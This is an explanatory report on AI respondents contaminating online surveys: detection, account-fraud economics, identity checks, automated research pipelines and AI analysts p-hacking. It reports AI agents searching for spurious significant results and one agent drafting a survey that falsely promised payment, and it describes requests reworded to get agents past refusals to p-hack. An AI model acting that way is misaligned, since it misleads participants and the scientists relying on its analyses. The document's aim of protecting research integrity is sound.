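Education may be a bigger problem. In Pew's survey, Sentry flagged people with a high school education or less 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Some of these people may have been bogus respondents who lied about their schooling, which is how Mercer explains the high rates among people who said they were young or Hispanic. But 70% of those who failed Sentry gave a problematic written answer, and a genuine participant who writes little or poorly might fail for that reason. Weighting the sample to restore the share of less educated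 people would not recover the views of those the test removed.

A second check can make a flag much more reliable. If everyone flagged in the 10,000-person example also took a test as accurate as Prolific's mouse tracking, about 90% of those who failed both would be AI respondents. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because one unusual habit or device can cause a person to fail both. Wang and colleagues recommend that a person review flagged responses and that researchers not exclude anyone or withhold pay based on a score alone. Researchers can also leave a doubtful response out of the analysis and still pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected of using AI.

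## What would keep participant pools human?

Wrongly flagging honest participants can cost them money, so it would be better to stop agents from joining a pool than to catch them afterwards. The right measures depend on who is cheating. Someone running hundreds of fake accounts will stop if they lose money. An ordinary member who sometimes asks ChatGPT for help is harder to deter, because they are a real person who has passed every identity check.

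### What a fake account earns

Westwood estimates that an AI agent can complete a typical survey for about $0.05 and collect $1.50, a margin of about 97%. A model running on the fraudster's own computer would cost even less. But the estimate leaves out the cost of accounts. A fraudster has to create or buy each one, and loses it when the platform bans it.

Suppose the platform has the same chance of catching the account in every survey, and that it then refuses payment for that survey and closes the account. The average profit over the account's life is:

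profit = (pay × (1 − chance of a ban) − running cost) / chance of a ban − cost of the account

The account costs below are assumptions: $5 for an account that needs only an email address and a phone number, and $50 for one that needs someone's identity document and a matching face.

| Chance of a ban per survey | Average number of surveys attempted | Profit on a $5 account | Profit on a $50 account |
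|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $138.50 | $93.50 |
| 3% | 33 | $41.83 | −$3.17 |
| 10% | 10 | $8.00 | −$37.00 |
| 50% | 2 | −$3.60 | −$48.60 |

Identity checks and bans work best together, because the expensive account becomes unprofitable once the chance of a ban exceeds about 3% per survey, while the cheap one stays profitable up to about 22%. A platform that waits for researchers to complain won't reach even 3%, since researchers approved nearly all the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Xu and Malkin suspect that Prolific's complex rules on rejecting work, which protect participants, also discourage researchers from reporting AI use.

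Limiting how many surveys each account can take slows fraudsters down. At 20 surveys a day, a fraudster earns back the price of a $50 account in two days. At three a week, that takes about 12 weeks, during which the platform can repeat its identity checks. To make $1,000 a week, the fraudster would need about 230 accounts instead of five, which would cost $11,500 up front.

Honest members would lose income too. The workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues averaged at least 45 submissions a month, so a limit of three a week would cut their work by about 70%. The platform would need over three times as many members to get the same number of answers.

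Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes a panel that combines such limits with other checks. Members must have an American mobile number from a paid carrier, and the company checks their location and compares their details with public records. Verasight, which sells access to this panel, argues that the limits leave "no upside" to deploying a sophisticated agent. That is an overstatement, because a $5 account would earn back its price after four surveys. Verasight respondents also failed the AI tests used by Zhang and colleagues significantly more often than people tested in person.

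Good detection also raises the cost of running an agent. The one agent that evaded all of Zhang's tests cost over six times as much to run as the survey paid, and took 22.5 minutes to answer questions that people finished in 8.2. Even if accounts were free, its running cost would have to fall by 84% for it to break even.

Someone who wants to manipulate a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $50 each, the 3,000 or so accounts needed to get 50 fake answers into a poll drawn from a large panel would cost $150,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government.

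### What an ID check can't tell

In the strictest common check, a new member photographs a government document and takes a selfie, and the platform compares the two. This makes it hard for one person to open many accounts. Zhang and colleagues examined how platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, enroll members and concluded that their procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. However, *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, a comment published in January 2026, argues that most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human.

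Westwood points out that an identity check doesn't guarantee that the person who passed it will complete the survey. A fraudster can also buy an account that someone else verified, as people did with MTurk accounts. Requiring repeated selfies would make purchased accounts less useful, but a real member could still take the selfie and then let an AI agent complete the survey.

An honest participant who sometimes lets AI answer doesn't need to buy an account and mainly wants to save effort on a dull question. Banning that person would remove someone who answers most studies unaided. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), writing for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), make a similar distinction in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. They list four ways respondents use AI: to polish an answer, to write one, to complete the whole survey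 through an agent, or to answer through a "digital clone" trained on their own past writing. They think instructions and disclosure can deal with some of these uses, such as help with writing, while deceptive use calls for detection and controls on the survey process.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* ranks tasks with a lot of writing as the riskiest, lists reaction-time tasks in a browser as an emerging concern, and rates supervised or identity-vetted settings as safer. These categories can overlap. For example, an essay task on Prolific involves both a lot of writing and vetted participants. Asher and colleagues found that about 9% of Prolific participants had not typed their own text, which suggests that for written answers the task matters more than the vetting.

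### Five versions of one survey

Xu and Malkin tested several measures against AI-assisted answers. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 Americans with approval rates above 98%, and they published the results a year later. Participants answered questions about drones and privacy for $15 an hour.

| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
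| Longer, 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| With a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Ordinary, 5 minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| With pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The choice of platform mattered far more than anything else. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants in the ordinary version had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Such addresses may mean that participants were working together.

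In the request, the researchers explained that they needed real people's opinions and asked participants to agree to work without AI. Suspected use fell from four people to none, but chance would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at a Vienna university, cites a Prolific estimate that reminders can cut AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. Deterrents don't stop everyone, as the Asher study showed, but a request is worth including because it takes almost no effort and kept Anthropic's Claude from taking the survey.

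Disabling pasting had a worse side effect. Of the 51 MTurk participants, 15 gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, so blocking chatbots doesn't ensure that people think about the questions. The apparent fall in AI use is also uncertain, because Xu and Malkin normally detected AI through pasting and had to judge these responses in other ways. In this version, 31.4% of participants said they had used AI, although some may have been clicking at random.

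WULab recommends preventing copying and pasting, while Xu and Malkin recommend allowing and recording it. Xu and Malkin have the better argument for most surveys, because a block removes some of the best evidence of AI use and Claude could type its answers instead. But they tested the block only on MTurk, and they suspect it would work better elsewhere.

### Better pay and shorter studies

WULab also recommends short, engaging studies and pay of at least $12 an hour. The evidence on length is mixed. Xu and Malkin found no significant difference between five-minute and ten-minute studies, while Sehgal and colleagues, with far more data, found more ChatGPT use in longer studies. Short studies are sensible anyway, because tired people give poor answers even when they don't use a chatbot.

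Better pay is fairer to participants, but it also makes fake accounts more profitable. If a survey paid $3 instead of $1.50, a $50 account would make money until the chance of a ban reached 5.6%, about twice the earlier threshold. Sehgal and colleagues also found more ChatGPT use in better-paid studies, although those studies may have been harder. Higher pay is therefore safest on platforms where fake accounts are already expensive.

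WULab also suggests assessing participants in a short first study and inviting only those who do well to the main study. This should remove careless people, but it could backfire with AI agents, which often do better than people on ordinary quality checks.

### Supervised sessions and random addresses

A researcher who watches participants in a laboratory or on a video call can prevent most AI use, but supervision is expensive. A ten-minute study of 500 people costs about $1,040 on Connect. If an assistant earning $20 an hour spent 15 minutes on each participant, including the gaps between sessions, supervision would add $2,500 and more than triple the cost. Supervision may also change how people behave. In a supervised pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin didn't see some habits that are common online, such as visiting other websites during the survey.

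Software could do some of the supervising. Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those used for exams, or that researchers require screen recordings as a last resort. Westwood thinks lockdown software is probably impractical because so many people take surveys on their phones. Neither method would stop someone from consulting a chatbot on a second device.

Address-based sampling keeps fraudsters from volunteering, because the researcher invites only people at randomly drawn addresses. If a survey contacts 10,000 of a country's 100 million addresses, someone who controls 100 addresses has only about a 1% chance of being invited. This makes farms of fake accounts nearly useless. But a person who is invited can still ask a chatbot to write the answers.

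### Are first-party panels already good enough?

In the letter that PNAS rejected, Rothschild and colleagues describe some survey methods as "largely insulated" from the risk of AI agents. They also warn that exaggerated fears could divert money from more serious problems.

The low rates that the Gordon and Zhang teams found on Prolific mostly support the letter on agents. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, rightly adds that cheap respondents are poor value if the researcher has to discard most of their data. In the comparison by Gordon and colleagues, a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on first-party panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific benefits from that comparison, and a lower threshold might well narrow the gap.

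For a short experiment with rating scales, a well-run first-party panel is probably good enough now. Researchers who need written answers should also record pasting and ask participants not to use AI, or supervise them if the text is the main evidence. A poll of a close election needs more protection, because someone may be willing to lose money to change the result.

The panels also have to maintain their quality. Zhang and colleagues want outsiders to keep checking them, and they offer their study as a template for those checks. They advise researchers to vary their tests so that fraudsters can't prepare for them.

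### What panel companies and researchers should disclose

A researcher choosing a panel usually can't see how it keeps fraudsters out. Westwood therefore wants companies to disclose five things:

- how often they verify members again
- how many surveys a member may take
- how many each participant has taken in the past 1, 7 and 30 days
- which quality checks the participant has passed or failed, and any past reports of AI use
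- whether the participant is in the registered location or using a VPN, which can hide it

He would treat any company that refuses as high-risk. The AAPOR task force's report encourages companies to provide similar information, ideally in a form that software can read, but imposes no requirements on them. Four of the letter's five authors also served on the task force, so the two documents are not independent. Still, the letter's critics and supporters should both want this information, because it would show whether the panels are as secure as their owners say.

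The task force did propose requiring researchers to report the number of human respondents, whether AI conducted interviews, generated responses or analyzed data, and how people checked its work. In May 2026 these rules were awaiting a vote by AAPOR's members. Reporting the number of humans would identify studies that openly used AI-generated answers, but it would do little about hidden AI agents, since researchers would count them as people.

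*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends a minimum reporting checklist for studies in vulnerable settings, and analyses of how much contamination would change the result. A psychologist could use the mixture formula to see whether an effect would survive if 1%, 5% or 10% of the answers came from AI. Xu and Malkin similarly advise caution about small effects. Such an analysis is useful because nobody has to identify the AI answers, though it requires a guess about how they differ from human ones.

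### The price of stricter checks

Identity checks are hardest to justify in research on sensitive topics. Someone may describe suicidal thoughts or illegal drug use anonymously, but not after sending a company a passport photo. Pew lost many careful participants for this reason when it tried to match people to voter records. A platform can reduce the problem by hiding identities from researchers, though participants still have to trust the platform.

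Strict checks can also shut out members of rare groups. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports a survey of people who have difficulty speaking and use devices to communicate. Because the group is small and hard to reach, the researchers shared the link widely and offered payment. They excluded 610 responses and asked the remaining 82 respondents for proof, such as a photograph of the device or evidence of membership in a relevant organization. Only 53 stayed in the study. The researchers acknowledge that some of the other 29 may have been genuine users who could not or would not provide proof. Excluding even ten genuine users would be a serious loss for such a small sample.

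Going back to the laboratory would exclude some of the people whom online studies reached. According to AIhub's *how the internet and its bots are sabotaging scientific research* (2025), online studies let researchers reach poorer people and rural communities many hours from a university. They also made research affordable for scholars without large grants. A well-funded laboratory can afford an extra $2,500 for supervision, but a doctoral student with $1,500 would have to cut the sample from 500 people to about 210, too few to detect many of the small effects that psychologists study.

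## How much of a behavioral study can AI now do by itself?

Stricter checks make participants more expensive, while nearly everything else in a study is getting cheaper. An automated research pipeline is a system of AI agents that carries out several or all stages of a study, from hypothesis to write-up. The best pipelines can take a short online experiment from idea to draft manuscript in less than a day of computing time. People still have to choose a suitable task, get ethics approval and pay the participants.

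The most detailed accounts concern a system owned by Explore Science, an Australian company that funded the work and employs some of the authors. *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) described how more than 50 agents, built on standard commercial models, produced three psychology manuscripts. The journal version, *Closing the Empirical Loop* (2026), added tests of what happens when the system repeats a study or runs without some of its parts.

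The researchers recruited 288 people through Prolific, and 277 gave usable data. The system used this dataset for all three manuscripts. The system found no link between how precisely people remember what they have just seen and how well they rotate objects in their minds. People with vivid mental imagery were no more influenced by earlier trials than others. Memory precision also barely predicted broader spatial reasoning.

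| Stage | Average time per study | Average AI cost | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and literature | 1 h 59 min | $6.69 | Two tasks and a questionnaire to build on |
| Study plan | 17 min | $1.91 | Limits set by the ethics approval |
| Recruitment setup | 30 seconds | $0.08 | A finished experiment, the launch, about $4,500 for participants |
| Data analysis | 8 h 32 min | $52.61 | Nothing |
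| Figures | 3 h 46 min | $29.16 | A choice between versions |
| Writing | 1 h 45 min | $15.54 | Nothing |
| Evaluation, internal review and formatting | 35 min | $8.13 | Some table formatting |
| Total | 16 h 55 min | $114.12 | |

The participants cost about 40 times as much as the AI did for one study, and 13 times as much as it did for all three.

### Finding a question

Agents are good at covering a lot of literature. The Explore Science system examined 1,000 to 3,000 publications per study, and each manuscript cited 40 to 50 that the system had verified. When the team removed the search tool, the system invented six references on average, and the newest paper it cited dated from 2019, on average, instead of 2025.

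It is harder to say how good agents are at choosing questions. Wehr and colleagues restricted the system to three measures, so it mostly chose which relationships between them to examine. Expert readers thought some of its ideas were original, but in one manuscript the system presented a link between imagery and memory precision as novel without mentioning closely related research.

Some newer systems get less guidance. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person describes an area in one or two sentences, and a general-purpose coding agent proposes questions and picks one. The agent generated 77 candidate questions across nine fields, all about societal problems that it could study with open data, without recruiting participants. The paper reports every run, which is useful because people usually select which outputs of such systems to show.

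### Choosing what to ask participants

Software can calculate which questions would best separate rival theories. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built a system called Auto-Psych that does this for three classic problems in cognitive psychology:

- **Subjective randomness:** people see two sequences of coin flips and say which looks more random.
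- **Reference games:** people guess which object a speaker means from a single word.
- **The number game:** people judge whether a number such as 64 belongs with examples such as 8, 16 and 32.

Auto-Psych ran live experiments on coin flips and reference games. For the number game, it drew on an existing dataset of 272,700 responses.

The researchers start the system with theories from the literature, rewritten as programs that predict how likely people are to give each answer. Auto-Psych then looks for the questions with the highest expected information gain:

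expected information gain = current uncertainty about which theory is right − average uncertainty after seeing the answers

Suppose two theories are equally credible, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which is right. If both predict that 80% of people will pick the same sequence, the answers provide no information about which theory is right. If one predicts 80% and the other 20%, a single answer provides about 0.28 bits on average. This method can only distinguish between theories that someone has already proposed. Prystawski and colleagues also cite simulations in which randomly chosen experiments sometimes led to better estimates.

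People also supplied much of the experiments. Wehr and colleagues gave their system a finished web experiment, and Auto-Psych's agents wrote code from strict templates. One template contained an error, so the coin-flip questions did not appear in random order.

Simulated participants can help find problems in a study before real people take part. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes a tool that turns published studies into protocols that AI agents can complete. One research team used the tool to debug decision-making experiments before collecting data.

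### An experiment with no experimental condition

The AI Village project gives several AI agents their own computers, a group chat and a goal. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes what happened when the goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI.

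Opus 4.1 planned 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, which would be fewer than two people per condition if each person saw only one. The plan also assumed rooms and experimenters that did not exist. GPT-5 wrote a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but never sent it to anyone. The project's staff worried that the agents would mislead participants, so they eventually stepped in and suggested a design that needed no money or ethics approval.

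In 30 hours spread across two weeks, the agents recruited 39 people, mostly through an email campaign and a post on Twitter. Most of the email addresses were made up. The final survey also left out the experimental condition, so the study had no conditions to compare.

These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably avoid some of the mistakes. But the Explore Science system also used 2025 models, and the contrast suggests that much of an agent's success depends on what people prepare for it. An agent can't easily leave out a condition when it runs a hosted experiment with the conditions already built in.

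### Recruitment, ethics and money

Recruitment is easy to automate once the experiment exists, because Prolific lets programs create and manage studies. The Explore Science system could have launched its study without help, but the researchers chose to check the settings and launch it by hand. Two of them monitored messages from participants throughout the study.

Later systems recruited people without that manual step. Auto-Psych posted its experiments, waited for the data and moved on to the next round, as did AutoCog, described in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). A single Stanford ethics protocol covered all of Auto-Psych's experiments, and the software added the researchers' consent form to each one. An ethics committee may therefore approve a type of experiment without seeing the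 questions an agent later chooses.

Auto-Psych paid each participant $1.40 for a coin-flip experiment that took about five and a half minutes and $0.50 for a reference game that took about two and a half. At those rates, participant pay for its 18 live experiments came to roughly $1,400, or $78 per experiment, before platform fees. Brown University estimates that a researcher using traditional methods would need about 20 weeks to run five successive experiments with 500 participants.

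This speed doesn't extend to research that depends on personal contact. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) assigns many of an interview project's routine steps to AI but lists no substitute for a person in recruiting interviewers or conducting long interviews.

### Analyzing the data

Analysis took half of the Explore Science system's computing time and almost half of its AI budget. The agents wrote about 7,700 lines of code per study, fixing errors as they went. Expert readers praised the data cleaning and the choice of statistical methods, but they also found mistakes that a careful coauthor should have caught:

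- The first manuscript did not discuss a significant relationship between memory errors and imagery that appeared in its own results.
- The second treated two perfectly correlated measures as if they were independent, and gave different participant numbers in different sections.
- The third applied a theory of visual memory to unrelated tasks, and its tables contained the word "Negligible" where effect sizes should have been.

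Another problem is that the third study had only 277 participants, about half of the 566 the system had calculated it needed. With a sample of that size, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.12 in either direction. That is slightly larger than the median effect of 0.10 in the replications by Tyner and colleagues, so the data can't rule out effects of a size that psychologists often study.

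When Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times from the same question, the analyses differed considerably but reached the same broad conclusions. This suggests that random variation in the software had little effect on those conclusions, but all five runs could share a mistake. The team also found that conceptual errors made early tended to survive later checks.

### Theories that predict better

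Machines could propose experiments, run them and learn from the results before chatbots existed. *Automating the practice of science* describes Adam, a robot that worked out which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. AutoCog and Auto-Psych apply the same approach to theories of the mind. After each experiment, agents look for where the leading theory's predictions differ from people's answers, then write new theories to account for the differences.

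Both teams first tested their systems on simulated data generated from a known theory. The systems usually recovered something close to that theory, even when the researchers had deliberately made it strange. This suggests that the agents were not just repeating theories from the literature, although AutoCog needed more rounds to recover some of the stranger theories.

Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than published theories did for all three problems. The evidence is weakest for coin flips, because the researchers estimated accuracy from the same data the system had used to develop its theories. For the number game, they estimated it from responses to questions the system had not chosen.

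In the best test, a preregistered reference-game experiment with 1,108 people, two of the three theories Auto-Psych had found beat the strongest starting theory. The comparison was demanding because most of the starting theories had come from an earlier Auto-Psych analysis of published data.

The winning theories are also complicated. The one for coin flips has 17 general parameters and another 6 for each participant, while no published theory in the comparison had more than 7 in total. Some of the complexity was useless. The winning reference-game theory, for instance, had a term for whether a picture was in color, although every picture was. The researchers could remove a few such parts with little loss of accuracy, but removing more made the predictions worse. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that a theory may predict well without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

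AutoCog's main finding concerns how people choose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. After ten small experiments with 250 people in total, the system proposed that a one-point advantage matters more between low ratings than between high ones. In a preregistered follow-up, people preferred the option with the advantage between low ratings 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were indifferent.

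A related prediction received only weak support. People chose the expected option 74.5% of the time when the same differences were moved up the scale, down from 77.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for that change included zero. Jagadish and colleagues note that the finding resembles a central idea of prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make decisions. The discovery is real but modest, like those in most good psychology papers.

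### Manuscripts and posters

The Explore Science system wrote manuscripts of 7,000 to 8,000 words for about $16 each, not counting figures and formatting. Readers found the prose clear and professional, though some claims were too confident. Auto-Psych doesn't write papers, and its creators wrote theirs themselves.

Posters are even cheaper to generate. *Paper2Poster* (2025) describes a system that turns a finished paper into a poster for $0.55 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or for less than half a cent with small open models. *VASP* (2026) compared seven systems and reported costs between $1.03 and $11.70 per poster. In that comparison, Paper2Poster cost $2.72 and took 14.5 minutes. The two papers' prices probably differ more because of the models used than because of any change in the task.

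These tools lay out existing research, so we can learn little from them about how well AI can do a study. But a professional-looking poster is no longer evidence that anyone spent much time on it.

### What reviewers made of AI's papers

The best-known attempt to get an AI-written paper through peer review comes from machine learning, where an experiment usually means running code and needs no participants. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system from the company Sakana AI that produced papers for about $15 each. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested the system independently and found a cost of $6 per manuscript, but 5 of the 12 ideas failed, and each manuscript took about 3.5 hours of human work, not counting initial setup.

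In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested a later version that writes its experiment code from scratch, so the $15 figure doesn't apply to it. They submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One manuscript scored high enough that the organizers would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned.

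Passing peer review at the workshop was easier than the phrase suggests, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. People had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage. The result can't show whether the AI papers were as good as typical submissions, because even if they were, one or none of the three would have passed about 22% of the time. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

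*The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026) describes a newer system that also covers the whole process up to the manuscript, but again only for computational research.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required AI to be the main author and used AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models scored every complete paper, human experts assessed the top 79, and the organizers accepted 48.

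The AI reviewers rated the papers very differently. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected it reported only favorable results. The AI reviewers caught some real errors, such as a statistic that differed between the text and a table.

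Fifty-six percent of the papers cited at least one work that an automated check could not find. Some of these may have been real works that the check missed, but the authors also complained about invented references.

The evidence is weak for Bianchi and colleagues' suggestion that better papers involved more human guidance. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23% of submissions and 15% of acceptances, a gap that could be due to chance. Papers in which AI did more than half the work at every stage were about as common among acceptances as among submissions. All these figures also depend on authors' self-reports.

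Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, said in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025) that those she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". A reviewer who checks only for errors might well accept such papers. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that a similar event, the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists, received 114 submissions, 82 of them AI-generated, and accepted 42.

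### Sound, thin and fabricated studies

The same tools can speed up sound studies, produce thin but genuine ones, or fabricate them entirely. AutoCog's follow-up experiment is a good example of a sound study because the researchers stated their predictions in advance, tested them on new people, and reported the weak result along with the strong ones. Automation made it practical to run ten experiments before settling on a theory, which few psychologists would have time to do.

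Fabricating data instead of recruiting participants would have cut the cost of one Explore Science study by 98%, from about $4,600 to $114, and removed the need for ethics approval. Simulating participants is not difficult, since researchers already do it for legitimate reasons, as both theory-building teams did when they tested their systems. A dishonest researcher could present similar data as real, and a reviewer who saw only the manuscript would have little chance of noticing.

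A study can be thin without being dishonest. The three Explore Science manuscripts used real people's answers, but their research questions came largely from the measures available. Once the researchers had paid for the data, each additional manuscript cost only about $114.

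## What happens to the evidence when a study costs almost nothing?

When an extra manuscript costs $114, a researcher can afford to test ideas that would never have justified months of work. This can make published findings less reliable even if nobody cheats, because significance tests sometimes give false positives. The less plausible the ideas people test, the larger the share of positive results that are false.

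### The share of positive results that are true

The arithmetic is the same as for flagged participants, with true hypotheses in place of AI respondents. It needs the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the false-alarm rate (the chance of a significant result when there is no effect) and the statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists):

share of positive results that are true = (share true × power) / (share true × power + (1 − share true) × false-alarm rate)

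Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power and the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If 100 of the hypotheses are true, the studies will detect 80 of them and produce 45 false alarms from the other 900, so 64% of the positive results will be true.

| Hypotheses that are true | False-alarm rate | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
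| 1 in 50 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The last row shows what happens if analysts also try several analyses and report the most favorable one, which raises the false-alarm rate.

Running more studies doesn't change these percentages by itself. Ten times as many studies of the same kind would produce ten times as many true findings and ten times as many false ones. The share of findings that are true falls if low costs lead people to test weaker ideas or search harder for a result. A psychologist who can run only one study a year will pick her most promising idea, but if she can run a study overnight, she has little reason not to test her fiftieth-best idea too.

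Many fully automated papers already exist. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 policy evaluations that AI agents wrote without human guidance. It is much less clear whether such work has lowered the share of true findings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews several studies of AI's effect on research, including one of 41 million papers that linked AI use to higher output and narrower topics. None of those studies measured autonomous agents or checked whether the results were correct.

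### Ninety-six predictors, 288 papers

The clearest demonstration of mass-produced findings comes from finance. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) combined items from company accounts into 31,460 candidate predictors of stock returns. Removing duplicates and measures with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a first test, which sorted stocks into ten groups by the measure and compared the groups' returns. Stricter ways of grouping the stocks left 640. Only 183 still predicted returns after the researchers allowed for six known influences, and 96 survived a comparison with similar predictors in the literature.

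The researchers then had language models write papers about each surviving measure. GPT-3.5 named the measures, calling the ratio of current assets to a measure of earnings "Operating Liquidity Margin". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three versions of each paper, each with a different economic theory of why the measure should predict returns. The testing took about a day of computing, and writing the 288 papers took minutes. Some papers cited works that don't exist. Their supposed author was I. M. Harking, a joke about "HARKing", or hypothesizing after the results are known.

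The statistical tests were conventional and fairly strict, and the language models did not run them, so many of the 96 patterns may be real. But there are fewer separate discoveries than papers. Of the predictors in the researchers' list, 37 are the change in a company's common stock divided by some other item, and another 22 do the same with long-term debt issuance.

The theories are a bigger problem. A result is more believable if someone predicted it for a good reason before seeing the data. Here, the model could have written equally confident theories for pure noise. A reader would think the researchers had tested one plausible idea, when they had searched through 17,074.

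Novy-Marx and Velikov also note, on the other side, that scientists have often observed something first and explained it later, and that finance reviewers push authors to supply an economic story. They cite evidence that predictors from peer-reviewed papers and predictors from plain data mining both keep only about half their power on new data, which suggests that the human theories weren't adding much either. They propose judging a theory partly by the new predictions it makes, beyond the result it was written to explain. Generating papers from mined data suits any field with large existing datasets, and people already produce formulaic papers from public health databases.

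### Do AI agents search for significant results?

An agent can search data for a significant result without being told to cheat. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a behavioral dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result, that more educated people did fewer leisure activities each month. Its p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no relationship, was 0.019. But even ten unrelated variables make 45 pairs, and about two would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

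Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each recorded twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and encouraged the agents to discuss how exploratory it was.

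| Agent | Trials with a significant result, although no effect existed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Testing 18 independent outcomes once each would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so the OpenAI models must have searched more widely, for example by varying which participants they included or what they controlled for. GPT-6-Luna did much the same with data from three real studies where the team had made sure the treatment could have no effect. It reported significant results in 97% of the datasets based on these studies, and in 94% of those based on an online survey experiment.

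The analyses were mostly sound. When the team ran the agents' analysis code on fresh data with no effect, only 4 to 6% of the results were significant, as expected. The error came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, so a reviewer who checked the code would find nothing wrong. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 100% of the time when there was a real effect and 98% of the time when there was none, so its p-values were almost no help in judging whether an effect was real.

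These rates apply to open requests for a finding. An agent that has to test one stated outcome has less room to search. Agents also vary, as in another test where the team asked for the most statistically compelling result from a classic study of minimum wages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with that result because it had looked at about 30 results, while GPT-6-Luna was 1.7 times as likely as usual to choose its analysis when the result looked favorable.

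AI agents' refusals to p-hack, that is, to keep trying analyses until one is significant, can be easy to get around. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that employees testing versions of a product sometimes got an agent to search for a seven-day period with a significant result, or for reasons to remove an inconvenient date. The paper also cites an experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues in which rewording requests in this way got coding agents past their refusals.

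Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that depends on software being able to repeat its work. They rerun the agent hundreds of times on random parts of the data, measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks good, and raise the p-value accordingly. This cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. However, it also missed more real effects, detecting a modest one 50% of the time, compared with 79% for an analysis fixed in advance.

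### One dataset, many AI analysts

Human researchers often reach different answers when they analyze the same data, and AI makes it cheap to generate the whole range of answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran four models 4,946 times on three datasets. One question was whether people who watch more TV news have political views that fit their ideology better. Even among the runs that an AI auditor had approved, some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

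Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were told to look for evidence supporting it. Those looking for support backed the hypothesis more often, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected over half of the runs with the most biased instructions, but the difference persisted among the runs it approved. A dishonest researcher could run the agent many times, keep a favorable report and discard the rest.

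For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The agents used the same data as 73 human teams that had studied the question, and their estimates were mostly close to the human ones. When the prompt asked for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%. It had left out its rule for deciding what counted as support. This bias is easier to catch than a hidden search for favorable estimates, because a reader can compare the conclusion with the numbers.

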